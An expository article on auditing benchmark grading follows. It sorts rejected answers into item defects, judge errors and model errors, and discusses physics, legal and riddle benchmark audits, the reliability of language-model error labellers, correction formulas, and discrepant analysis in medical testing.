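*Jais 3*, in its audit of Arabic benchmarks, gives an example from an Arabic translation of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The question asks how many letters a child writes when she copies the alphabet several times. The answer key gives 130, which is right for the 26-letter English alphabet, but a reader of the Arabic question would probably use the 28-letter Arabic alphabet and answer 140. A judge that follows the key rejects 140 and looks too strict, although the translation caused the error.

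### Three questions in a fixed order

An auditor can separate such cases from a judge's errors by asking three questions about each rejected answer. Is the item well posed, meaning that the information given determines one answer? Is the answer key right? Is the response right? If the item is ill posed or the key is wrong, the case is an item defect. If both are sound and the response is right, the judge made an error. If the response is wrong instead, the judge was correct, and the case is a model error, a mistake by the model that wrote the response.

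The item comes first because nobody can tell whether a response is right without knowing what a right answer would be. When a case has two faults, the order also decides which one the auditor records. Suppose that 60 of 100 rejected answers belong to defective items, the judge overlooked an equivalent wording or formula in 50, and 20 have both faults. An auditor who checks the item first reports 60 item defects and 30 judge errors, while one who checks the judge first reports 40 item defects and 50 judge errors. Recording both faults for those 20 answers avoids the problem.

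Whether an item is well posed depends on what the model received. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules to individual cases. In one tax question from LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, the label was right according to the full statute, but the extract in the prompt left out the table of tax rates. An auditor who checked the label only against the full statute would have missed this omission.

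### The physics audit

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked these questions about six physics benchmarks. The Yale-led team wanted to know why leading models scored poorly on them when physicists reported that the same models were good at physics. Faculty and graduate researchers, working mostly in their own subfields, reviewed text-only questions with definite final answers. They gave each case one label, and an item defect took precedence over any other fault.

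| Benchmark | Total cases | Item defects | Judge errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 26 | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| **All six** | **308** | **194** | **95** | **19** |

Item defects make up 63% of the 308 cases, judge errors 31% and model errors 6%, but these figures combine two kinds of audit. On the first four benchmarks, the reviewers saw only questions on which the judge had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had up to five attempts on HLE-Physics and PHYBench and one on the other two. Of the 250 cases from these questions, 143 (57%) were item defects, 95 (38%) judge errors and 12 (5%) model errors. The selection left out all accepted answers, so the reviewers could not have found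 any that the judge had wrongly accepted.

On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, experts reviewed questions regardless of how the model had answered. They had no original verdicts on individual questions to check, so they could not count judge errors. Including these 58 cases lowers the judges' share without showing that the judges were any better, so 38%, which excludes them, is the fairer figure.

### Rules that reject correct formulas

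PHYBench and PRISM-Physics use rule-based judges, while HLE-Physics, the physics part of a difficult exam called Humanity's Last Exam, uses a language model. Among the rejected answers to sound questions, the rule-based judges were wrong about 40 of 43 on PHYBench and all 48 on PRISM-Physics, while the language model was wrong about only 4 of 12 on HLE-Physics.

The counts also give rough error rates. If every accepted answer was right, the PRISM-Physics judge rejected 48 of 74 correct answers (65%). It accepted fewer answers in a separate run, so the true rate may be higher. The PHYBench judge rejected correct answers to 40 of 84 questions (48%), even with up to five attempts at each. The rate was about 4% on both HLE-Physics (4 of 108) and UGPhysics, which combines a rule with a language-model judge. Ansari and colleagues had replaced UGPhysics's original judge model, GPT-4o, with a newer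 one, so the benchmark's published scores may contain more errors of this kind.

One of the PHYBench questions has three balls touching one another on a smooth surface, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball rests on top, every ball has weight *P*, and the question asks for the tension *T* in the rope. Each lower ball carries a third of the top ball's weight, which pushes it outwards with a force of *P* / (3√2). The rope pulls it inwards with a force of √3 *T*. Setting the two equal gives GPT-5.6 Sol's answer:

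*T* = *P* / (3√6)

The model's answer, *P* / (3√6), equals the answer key's √6 *P* / 18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the key's expression, and both are about 0.136*P*. PHYBench's judge, Expression Edit Distance, gave the answer 0 on a scale that measures how closely one formula resembles another, with 100 for a match.

The reviewers recorded a judge error, although a strict reviewer could object that the question does not say how tightly the rope was tied. If the lower balls still press against each other with a force *N*, the tension is *P* / (3√6) + *N*. Ansari and colleagues count a missing assumption as an item defect only if readers can't infer it from the question, and most physicists would infer that *N* is zero. Under a stricter rule, the case would be an item defect, and the judge's failure at algebra would not be counted.

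Reviewers found it difficult to tell item defects from judge errors. Two people labelled 196 of the 250 cases and disagreed on 56. In 34 of those, one chose item defect and the other judge error. Half of these 34 cases were from PRISM-Physics, so its split between 26 item defects and 48 judge errors is uncertain, although hardly any of its rejected answers seem to have been model errors.

### Wrong keys and missing information

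On HLE-Physics, the reviewers found defects in 86 of 202 questions (43%), even though they did not look at the questions the model got right. That rate is high for an exam written by experts. Ansari and colleagues also cite an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30% of the same exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

Some defects are easy to verify. One HLE-Physics question about the apparent angles between stars asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄). The key gives −√2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, and the key must be wrong. The model answered 2 − √2, and the reviewer traced the key's error to the last line of arithmetic. In PRISM-Physics, a multiple-choice question asks for an electron's time of flight without giving a distance or any timing data. The model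 replied that the question did not determine an answer, and the judge rejected this because the key was 33 nanoseconds.

Other defects depend on how one reads the question. One UGPhysics question is whether a particle on a spring can return to its resting position faster with less friction than the critical amount. The answer key has "no", and the model answered "yes". According to the reviewer, critical friction gives the fastest return *without overshooting*, but the question leaves out that condition. One could blame the question for the omission or the key for assuming the condition. Both count as item defects, so the choice determines which one to repair but doesn't affect the totals.

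The reviewers of these four benchmarks saw the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI system. Both may have made them more likely to blame the answer key. On HLE-Physics, 13 of the 24 disagreements between reviewers were about whether the item or the model was wrong, so there may be more than 8 true model errors among the 98 cases. Reviewers would have to have blamed the item for a great many model errors for such errors to be the main cause. A blind review of a sample, in which experts solve the question before seeing any answer, would show how often reviewers made this mistake.

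### What the corrected scores mean

After the audit, Ansari and colleagues ran the models on the corrected benchmarks, using the same language-model judge for all six. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's average score per attempt.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
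| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

On the first four benchmarks, the correction removed every item that the reviewers had found defective. For HLE-Physics, this explains the whole rise. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 96 accepted answers per attempt, and 78.7% on 116 questions is about 91. The model therefore had slightly fewer accepted answers than before, and its score rose because the correction removed 86 questions that it had failed. Removing any other 86 failed questions would have raised the score by about as much, so the size of the rise is not evidence that the reviewers were right about the defects. If they were right, the new score is a fair estimate.

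On PHYBench, by contrast, removing 13 questions could have raised the score from 26.5% to 30.5% at most. The number of accepted answers per attempt rose from about 27 to 79, mainly because the new judge recognises equivalent formulas.

CMT-Benchmark, a set of questions on condensed matter theory, gives the best evidence that repairing items can change a score. One of the 50 questions was dropped and 29 were repaired, while the judge stayed the same. The number of accepted answers per attempt rose from about 31 to 43. But only one expert worked on each question and was allowed to use AI tools, which could have made some of the new answer keys closer to the models' answers.

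The CritPt scores are the hardest to compare. The organisation Artificial Analysis measured the original score of 32.3%. The official answer keys are not public, so the experts derived their own for the 56 questions they reviewed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% with those keys and the original wording. Even if it had failed the other 14 questions, it would have scored 66% on the full set, about twice the published figure. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in grading. That is plausible, but the keys and the judge changed at the same time, and the model's access to tools may have changed too.

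### Finding suspicious keys from the models' answers

Expert review of every item is expensive. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for a cheaper way to decide which items to review. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Land and Bikel applied it to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some items were ordinary multiple-choice questions, and others asked which of several responses was best.

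For a model of ability θ, the probability of choosing the keyed answer is

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) · σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The weakest models choose the keyed answer with probability *c*, and the strongest with probability *d*. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each item twice, once with *d* set to 1, so that more able models match the key more often, as they should, and once with *d* set to 0, so that they match it less often. The key is suspect if the second curve fits better. On a four-option question, for example, the weakest models might choose the keyed answer a quarter of the time by guessing, while the strongest almost never choose it.

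The method flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4, which was one of the 114 models, classified 81% of them as wrongly keyed or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, it classified 95% as wrongly keyed. A simpler method, which ranks items by how many of the ten most able models answered differently from the key, reached 91.5%, so an auditor can get most of the benefit without fitting any curves.

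These percentages partly measure agreement among strong models, because GPT-5.4 based its labels on other strong models' judgements. A question with a tempting wrong answer can also produce the suspicious pattern, if weak models guess at random and strong ones all choose that answer. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason to review an item, but not as enough to change the answer key.

Reading flagged items by hand revealed three recurring sources of wrong labels. The most common was a mechanical rule used to build the benchmark. In RM-Bench, for instance, some items pair a good answer that had to be short with a longer answer containing a deliberate error. The short answer is always labelled as the better one, even where its brevity is a worse fault than the error. Other wrong labels had been copied unchecked from an older dataset into a newer benchmark. The remaining items, such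 as questions with duplicate options or pairs of nearly equivalent responses, had no single best answer.

Wrong keys can also make a judge look better than it is. Six of the 114 models were reward models, which are trained to score responses, so they can act as judges. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the suspicious keys on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have been trained on the benchmark data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell which. Either way, correcting the keys would lower its measured accuracy relative to other judges.

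The audit in *Jais 3* also began with models' failures. Three models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed only the items that at least one strong model had answered wrongly. They removed an item only if all three found a fault serious enough to prevent reliable scoring, even if they disagreed on what the fault was. Among the 3,634 removed items, they attributed about 51% of the faults to the answer key, 29% to the answer options and 20% to the question. They removed 18.2% of the items in MedAraBench, a medical benchmark, and scores rose by 9.3 points on average.

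Two of the reviewing models were also among the models tested, so they may have removed questions they had failed themselves. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained the most on MedAraBench, at 14.3 points, but Qwen3.5-397B, which did no reviewing, gained 14.0, so any such effect was small. Model rankings hardly changed. A more serious weakness is that the approach misses a wrong answer key if the strong models all give the keyed answer. Item response theory has the same weakness.

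Some contradictions between labels can be found without any model answers. Xiao and Cai searched PolicyGuardBench, which asks whether an agent's actions broke a policy, for identical inputs with different labels. The test set contains 60 such groups, totalling 143 records. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 of those labels. The check does not show which labels are wrong, and the summaries of the agents' actions may omit details that distinguished the cases.

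### When both verdicts are defensible

A response can be ambiguous even if the question is sound and the key is correct, but the physics audit's three categories do not include this case. One HLE-Physics question asks about the force between the ends of a polymer, and its key gives a simple formula that holds for small extensions. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a longer formula with a minus sign and added that it reduces to the simple one when the extension is small. The reviewer accepted the answer because the sign only indicates the direction of the force, and recorded a judge error. Another physicist might have accepted only the key's formula, which would make the output ambiguous.

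Conventions can also make it hard to tell a model error from an item defect. Another question asked for the sum of the symmetry factors of some particle-physics diagrams. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found 48, 16 and 128 but added their reciprocals, which Ansari and colleagues count as answering a different question. Yet physicists often quote symmetry factors as fractions such as 1/48, so the model's reading was arguably reasonable.

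Legal texts offer more cases of this kind. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, tested language models on classifying how a later court treated an earlier decision. In one case, a court declined to follow a decision called *In re Matthews*. The reference label was "limited or distinguished", but the model chose "criticized or questioned" because the court had said that the rule in *Matthews* led to "unintended and inequitable results". Demir and Canbaz consider both labels defensible, since the court criticised the rule and for that reason refused to apply it. An automated grader that has to choose between categories faces the same difficulty, although the models in this study were not judging responses.

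To avoid such cases, they had left out citations that an earlier study had marked as open to reasonable disagreement. They had also allowed more than one correct label for 46 of the remaining 239, but they still missed the problem with *Matthews*.

Some disagreements have a plausible explanation but are still errors. In another case, a court corrected a claimant's overbroad reading of *Kail v. Heckler* and left the decision unchanged, but the model wrote that the court had narrowed the decision. A careful reader can settle this from the passage, so it is an ordinary model error. An auditor should call a case ambiguous only if someone who understands the text and the instructions would still defend the other verdict after hearing the objection to it.

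### Repair, removal or several acceptable verdicts

An auditor who finds a defective or ambiguous case can repair it, remove it or accept more than one verdict. Repair keeps the most information and is often possible. On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the experts found 51 defective items and repaired all but three. One CritPt question was about the energy of a magnetic system but didn't specify which of two common conventions to use. The two give energies that differ by a factor of four, so the expert wrote the convention into the question. The 143 defective items on the other four benchmarks might have been just as repairable if there had been time.

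Xiao and Cai point out that the kind of repair determines whether researchers can reuse old responses. If only the key or the judge changes, they can rescore the saved responses. In RuleArena Tax, a form tells taxpayers to enter zero if a subtraction gives a negative result, but the program that computed the keys did not apply this rule. In one case it carried forward −$1,090 and calculated a refund of $387, when the right answer was a tax bill of $703. Correcting the program changed 27 of 300 keys. Rescoring the saved responses raised Gemma 4 31B from 195 correct answers to 220 and Haiku 5.5 from 209 to 224, which reduced the gap between them from 14 to 4.

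If the question changes, the models have to answer it again. In RuleArena Airline, the model must calculate the total cost of a trip, but the rules don't specify which bags get the free allowance. One choice gives $1,019 and another gives $949, which is the answer in the key. An instruction to find the cheapest allocation would remove the ambiguity, but a model that answered $1,019 to the old question didn't have that instruction.

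Accepting both totals would avoid a new run. This works well if the auditor can list every acceptable answer. The CritPt question needs more care, because a judge that accepted either energy would also pass a model that had made a factor-of-four error. The judge should accept the second value only if the response states the matching convention.

Accepting several verdicts also makes a test easier to pass by luck. In the legal study, "limited or distinguished" was an acceptable label for 156 of the 239 citations, so a model that always chose it would score 65%. The best model scored 79.1%, only about 14 points higher.

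It is best to remove an item only when nobody can repair it or list its acceptable answers. Xiao and Cai ask anyone who removes items to report both the original and the remaining number of items, because the new score covers a different set of questions. For HLE-Physics, that means reporting a score of 47.3% on 202 questions alongside 78.7% on the remaining 116.

If the response itself is ambiguous, the auditor can make the judge's instructions more precise, since editing the question will not help. The instructions could say, for example, whether "1960" is acceptable when the key has "July 4, 1960". The auditor can then rescore the saved responses. Cases that remain ambiguous should not count for or against the judge. The auditor has to look for them among the correctly judged responses too, since removing only the misjudged ones would make the judge look better than it is. Suppose 80 of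 1,000 responses are ambiguous, and the judge disagrees with the reference label on 30 of these and on 70 of the rest. Its error rate on the clear responses is 70 / 920, or 7.6%. If 620 of the clear responses are correct, the benchmark score is between 62% and 70%, depending on how many of the 80 ambiguous responses the auditor accepts as correct.

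## Can a further model be trusted to label the errors?

The physics audit relied on experts to work through each question, but most auditors can't afford that. A language model can label thousands of misjudged cases cheaply, but it is usually worse at identifying the cause of an error than at detecting one. It may also be stricter or more lenient than people. If it resembles the judge, it may make the same mistakes and label the answer key as wrong.

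### Agreeing on the verdict but not the cause

In *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had native speakers grade models' answers to riddles from 57 communities. The graders marked each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or an admission of not knowing, and chose one of 13 response types. Two people independently graded 4,018 of the answers. Their kappa was 0.80 on whether an answer was correct but only 0.31 on its type, or 0.41 when different types within the same mark counted as partial agreement.

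One riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". The reference answer is *Schicksalstag* ("day of fate"), a name for 9 November, because Germans write the day before the month. Two of the models' answers name the American attacks of 11 September 2001. Both are plainly wrong, but one is labelled "right category, wrong entity" and the second "other". A third answer, the Reichstag fire of 1933, is labelled "hallucinated". Another grader might have seen the fire as a fateful event in German history and chosen "right category, wrong entity".

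Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to their guidelines, which were ambiguous on this and other points. One ambiguous point was whether a correct answer that differs from the reference needs the label "different valid answer" or can count as correct without it. Graders gave that label to 6.2% of responses and accepted another 9.5% without recording a type. That 9.5% also differed from the reference in some way, because a rule had already accepted all the exact matches. The category could therefore contain from 6% to 16% of responses, depending on how one reads its definition.

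Two language-model judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did about as well as people at judging correctness and labelling response types. Their kappas with the human graders were 0.79 to 0.81 for correctness and 0.38 to 0.52 for response types. Nguyen and colleagues considered the judges unreliable for error types and left their labels out of that analysis, though the human labels were hardly more consistent.

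Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, found a similar gap. They asked models for code that cannot work, such as code that uses a software package nobody has published. Claude Opus 4.6 then sorted the responses into hallucinations, refusals and correct answers, and agreed with human labellers on 130 of 138 (94%, kappa 0.91). It also labelled each hallucination according to whether the model had presented the invented code with confidence, voiced doubts but written it anyway, solved a different task without saying so, or produced degenerate output such as placeholders. Claude and the human labellers agreed on the behaviour in 67% of the 42 responses that both had called hallucinations.

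Even the 67% agreement is about what a labeller would achieve by always choosing confident fabrication, which accounts for 66% of all the hallucinations in the study. If the 42 responses had the same mix, the kappa would be about 0.35, close to the figures for the riddles. The sample is also so small that the true agreement could be anywhere from about 50% to 80%.

The 94% for outcomes is also somewhat inflated. People first labelled the responses without seeing the judge's labels, then re-examined every response where their label differed from the judge's. If they did not also re-examine the responses where the labels matched, this step could only raise the figure.

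Some causes are easy to name. Dasu and colleagues also labelled where a programmer's tools would first catch each hallucination. The code might fail to parse, parse but call something that doesn't exist, or run but contain a false comment. The judge and a blind human check agreed on these labels for 29 of 30 responses. Anyone can apply the test for these categories, but the behaviour categories require the labeller to interpret what the model was doing. The behaviour categories can also overlap, since a response can include a doubt and leave out part of the task.

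A labeller may also infer a cause from the material it receives instead of from the response. The judge in this study received a note explaining why each request was impossible. When a model reached its output limit without answering, the judge often labelled the empty response a refusal. Dasu and colleagues added a fixed rule that labels such responses as degenerate before they reach the judge. The rule affected only 33 of 6,137 responses, but in an audit of refusal artefacts, mistaking empty responses for refusals would produce the errors the auditor is trying to count.

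### Strict and lenient labellers

Two labellers can understand a category the same way but apply it with different strictness. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared human and model grades of the same material, including essays by language learners. Of the scores people gave the essays, 36.3% were in the top two of five levels. The share was at most 4.2% for each of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text.

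Some models matched human scores more often than others. Gemini gave exactly the human score in 29.8% of cases, about twice as often as the other two language models. A second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, did so in 51.0% of cases with one of its question formats, almost as often as one human rater matched the others (51.4%).

Suppose a judge gives an essay 3 and people give it 4. Most of these models would probably also give it 3, so as error labellers they would tend to say the judge was right and the human raters were generous. The Decider might blame the judge instead.

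The number of faulty reference labels an audit finds likewise depends on the labeller. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) looked for such labels in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two responses. Its method flags records that conflict with similar ones. A language model, the arbitrator, then decides whether the person chose the worse response.

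On the test set, models trained to follow human preferences disagreed with the human choice in 73% to 83% of the errors that the arbitrator confirmed. When arbitrators from three model families all had to confirm an error, the figure rose to between 87% and 95%. Requiring all three to agree therefore seems to leave out many of the doubtful cases. But the trained models may share preferences with the arbitrators that people do not have, so their support is weaker evidence than a fresh human label. An auditor who reports a share of label errors should at least state how many labellers had to agree.

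A random control can reveal a labeller that is too lenient. Song and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the arbitrator on HelpSteer2, a set of responses with human ratings. It confirmed a contradiction in 18 of 70 flagged pairs of records, but in only 4 of 70 pairs drawn at random from those the method had not flagged, so it was not approving everything it received. Even if all four were false alarms, the same false-alarm rate on flagged pairs would account for only about 4 of the 18 confirmations. That rate could be higher on flagged pairs, however, because whatever made them look unusual might also mislead the arbitrator.

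A labeller's strictness matters most when the result depends on how many cases it excuses. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) found 4,342 questions about images that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger model from the same family got wrong. Most of the answers are option letters, and fixed rules graded all but 0.4% of the answers, so judge errors should be rare. Defective questions are a more plausible alternative explanation, since a faulty answer key could mark the larger model's better answer as wrong. A labeller that called 5% of these questions defective would excuse the larger models on 217, while one that called 15% defective would excuse them on 651.

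Some explanations can be tested without a labeller. Saxena and colleagues checked whether the order of the answer options explained the smaller model's advantage in six of their strongest cases, all from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception. The advantage remained in every order they tried.

### When the labeller makes the judge's mistakes

To name the cause of a misjudged case, the labeller first has to work out whether the response was right. If it makes the same mistake as the judge, it will conclude that the verdict was correct and the reference label wrong, and report an item defect. If it is unsure, it may call the output ambiguous. Either way, the audit misses a judge error and makes the judge look better than it is.

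The two judges in the riddle study would be a risky combination of judge and labeller, because they share about two-thirds of their errors. If each had erred independently on 10% of the answers, they would have shared only about a tenth of their errors. Individually, they rejected 25% to 29% of the answers that native speakers labelled as valid alternatives to the reference, but only about 5% of those labelled simply as correct. Gemini, as the judge, might reject a local name for a game that the native speaker accepted. If DeepSeek doesn't recognise the name either, it will probably label the native speaker's verdict as wrong.

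Both judges were also lenient towards the strongest models. They jointly accepted 9.0% of the answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those by GPT-5.5. Self-preference can't fully explain the first figure, because DeepSeek accepted the same answers as Gemini. A labeller from another family might therefore miss these errors too.

Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 most confident errors made by the judge, Jev, in each of seven sets of graded material, 84 in all, and compared them with the verdicts of the three language models. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

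Models that share a strict standard would often repeat each other's answers for that reason alone. To allow for this, Rao and Callison-Burch calculated how often each model gave the same wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and human label. From these rates, they predicted that the models would repeat the wrong answer in 50.3% of verdicts. The shared standard therefore accounts for about half of the verdicts, but the models also tended to misjudge the same individual cases.

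More capable models did not avoid these mistakes. The share of repeated answers was 97.2% when Rao and Callison-Burch asked for more reasoning and 94.8% with a higher-priced model from each company. For the Decider's 84 most confident errors it was 86.5%, but that figure counts only identical wrong answers. On the essays, all 36 verdicts were wrong in the same direction as the Decider's, and 20 were even further below the human score. Including those 20, at least 238 of the 252 verdicts (94%) were wrong.

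A labeller might agree with Jev against the human labels for two broad reasons. The models may share a fault, such as reading the instructions too literally, avoiding the top levels or having learned the same habits from similar training data. In that case, the labeller would be excusing real errors. Or the human labels may depend on information the models lacked, such as a grading convention found only in the raters' instructions. The labeller would then have some reason to excuse Jev.

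Disagreement among the human raters is another possibility of the second kind. On the six sets with several raters, the raters disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Many of these outputs may be ambiguous, and no judge could have agreed with every rater on them. Disagreement can't explain the other ten errors, on which the raters were unanimous. Rao and Callison-Burch say that their data cannot separate the explanations. The 96.0% therefore shows that the models are not independent of Jev, but it doesn't show how many of Jev's verdicts were indefensible.

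The evidence from both studies is indirect, because the models were grading responses, not explaining another judge's errors. An error labeller also sees the reference label, which may correct some of its mistakes. But it could defer to that label too readily and blame the judge when the label is wrong. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* found a related tendency in GPT-4o, which overlooked ambiguous inputs and blamed the response.

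Choosing a labeller from another company reduces the risk of shared errors but does not remove it. Although the Decider is built on a Qwen model, its released training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label artificial examples. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models that repeated the Decider's errors, is a smaller model from the same family as Sol. Such connections are hard to find when developers don't disclose their training data, as with Jev.

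Two labellers from different families can still help an auditor find difficult cases. When the two riddle judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, two people also disagreed in 27% of cases, compared with about 3% when the judges agreed. People should therefore read the cases on which the labellers disagree, as well as a random sample of the others, because the labellers agree on the cases they both get wrong.

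### Correcting the shares for an imperfect labeller

If an auditor knows how often the labeller makes mistakes, the category shares can be corrected. Let *p* be the true share of ambiguous outputs among the misjudged cases. The labeller detects a fraction *s* of them and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the other cases. The share it reports, *q*, is then the sum of the correct and the wrong flags:

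*q* = *s* *p* + *f* (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the labeller detects half of the ambiguous outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the other cases. If it reports a share of 20%, the true share is

*p* = (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05) ≈ 33%

A more lenient labeller might detect 90% of the ambiguous outputs and wrongly flag 15% of the rest. It would flag 40% of the same cases, twice as many, but the correction again gives 0.25 / 0.75, or 33%. Labellers that differ greatly in strictness can therefore support the same conclusion, provided the auditor has measured both rates for each.

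The ambiguous outputs that the labeller misses end up in other categories. The next table uses invented counts to show how this could happen with 300 misjudged cases. The labeller has the same two rates for ambiguous outputs as in the first example.

| True cause | Cases | Labelled judge error | Labelled item defect | Labelled ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge error | 140 | 126 | 7 | 7 |
| Item defect | 60 | 12 | 45 | 3 |
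| Ambiguous output | 100 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Total** | **300** | **178** | **62** | **60** |

The labeller attributes 178 cases (59%) to judge error, but the judge caused only 140 (47%). Most of the extra cases are really ambiguous outputs. The count of item defects is close to correct, at 62 instead of 60, only because the labeller's mistakes nearly cancel out. It puts a quarter of the real item defects in other categories. To correct all three shares, the auditor writes one equation for each column, with the true counts as the unknowns, and solves the three together.

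The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of *s* and *f*. If people found 30 ambiguous outputs in the validation sample and the labeller had detected 15 of them, the labeller's true detection rate could plausibly be between 33% and 67%. The corrected share would then range from 24% to 54%, even if the false-flag rate were known exactly.

For rare categories, the false-flag rate matters more. If the labeller in the first example reported a share of 6%, the corrected share would be (0.06 − 0.05) / 0.45, or about 2%, so most of the flags would be false. A reported share below 5% would give a negative result, which can happen by chance or because the labeller behaves differently on the new cases than it did in validation. If *s* is hardly larger than *f*, the labeller can barely recognise the category and its counts are useless.

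An auditor who compares two judges should estimate the labeller's error rates separately for each. Suppose a third of each judge's misjudged cases are ambiguous, and the labeller detects half of these for both judges. Because it belongs to Judge A's family, however, it wrongly flags 20% of A's other cases as ambiguous, compared with 5% of B's. It would then report that 30% of Judge A's cases and 20% of Judge B's are ambiguous. Correcting both figures with the rates estimated from B's cases would change them to 56% and 33%, which widens the false difference.

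The correction also changes only the totals. The auditor learns that the labeller's count is missing about 50 ambiguous outputs, but not which ones. If the auditor wants to repair or remove the ambiguous cases, someone still has to find them.

### What a validation should report

The most important part of validating the labeller is having people label a sample of cases without seeing its labels. The sample has to include cases that the labeller did not put in the category, because people who read only the cases it flagged can find its false alarms but not the cases it missed. The auditor should report how well the labeller agrees with people alongside how well two people agree with each other.

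A random sample may contain too few cases from a rare category. A category with a 5% share would appear only about seven times among 140 cases. The auditor can instead sample separately from each group of cases that the labeller gave the same label, then scale up the results. In the table above, people could read all 60 cases labelled ambiguous and a random 60 of the other 240. They would find 50 ambiguous outputs in the first group and about 12 or 13 in the second. Multiplying the second number by four gives about 50 more, for an estimated total of 100 ambiguous outputs among the 300 cases. This method gives the corrected share without separate estimates of *s* and *f*.

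The validation should report agreement for each category and the number of cases in it. Dasu and colleagues did this for their three outcomes, where the judge found 42 of the 45 hallucinations and all 41 refusals. An overall figure, such as the 67% for behaviours, doesn't show whether the judge confuses all four behaviours or only two. If it confuses only two, the auditor could merge them.

Reliability can also vary with the material. In the riddle study, the judges' agreement with people ranged from a kappa of 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. A labeller validated on Catalan could do much worse on Swahili, so the sample should cover every kind of material for which the audit reports results.

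The auditor should name the model families of the judge, the labeller and the systems that wrote the responses, then repeat the labelling with a model from none of those families and compare how often each labeller marks the reference label as wrong. If a labeller from the judge's family does so in 40% of cases and an unrelated one in 20%, the first may be biased towards the judge or may apply a stricter standard to reference labels. To find out which, people can read the cases where only the first labeller marked the reference label as wrong, checking the answer before they see the judge's verdict.

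## What does an audit of disagreements alone miss?

An audit that starts from disagreements misses every mistake that the judge and the reference label share. Suppose a benchmark includes a question about who runs a certain company, and the name in its answer key is someone who has since left. A model gives the same outdated name, and the judge, relying on the same old information, accepts it. The verdict and the reference label are both wrong, but because they match, the response is not a misjudged case and no error labeller reads it.

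In an invented example, a judge and a reference label agree on 880 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. A third check, which makes no errors, covers the other 120 and finds the judge right on 60 of them. Adding those 60 to the 880 raises the judge's measured accuracy from 88% to 94%, but the new figure is correct only if all 880 shared verdicts are right. The table shows what happens if 26 of them are wrong.

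| | Cases | Judge right | Reference right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed, both right | 854 | 854 | 854 |
| Agreed, both wrong | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Disputed, judge right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Disputed, reference right | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **914** | **914** |

The judge's accuracy is then 91.4%. In general,

accuracy = (agreed cases − shared errors + disputes the judge wins) / all cases

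Reading the disputes gives the auditor every number in this formula except the shared errors. Leaving those out is the same as assuming there are none, so 94% is only an upper bound on the judge's accuracy.

The hidden errors can also distort the category shares. This judge made 86 errors, of which the auditor can see 60. Suppose outdated facts caused 5 of the visible errors and 20 of the hidden ones. The auditor would attribute 8% of errors to outdated facts, when they caused 25 of the 86, or 29%.

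### The same procedure in medical testing

Medical laboratories have used this procedure to evaluate new diagnostic tests. They run the new test and an established one on every specimen, then use a third test only where the two disagree. Statisticians call this discrepant analysis.

There was a good reason to settle disagreements with a third test. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) explains that a new test may detect infections that the established one misses. Without a third test, each of these correct detections would count as a false positive. The correction can be large. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, the specificity of a DNA test (the share of uninfected people it clears) rose from 88.6% to 93.6% after another method had settled the disputed samples.

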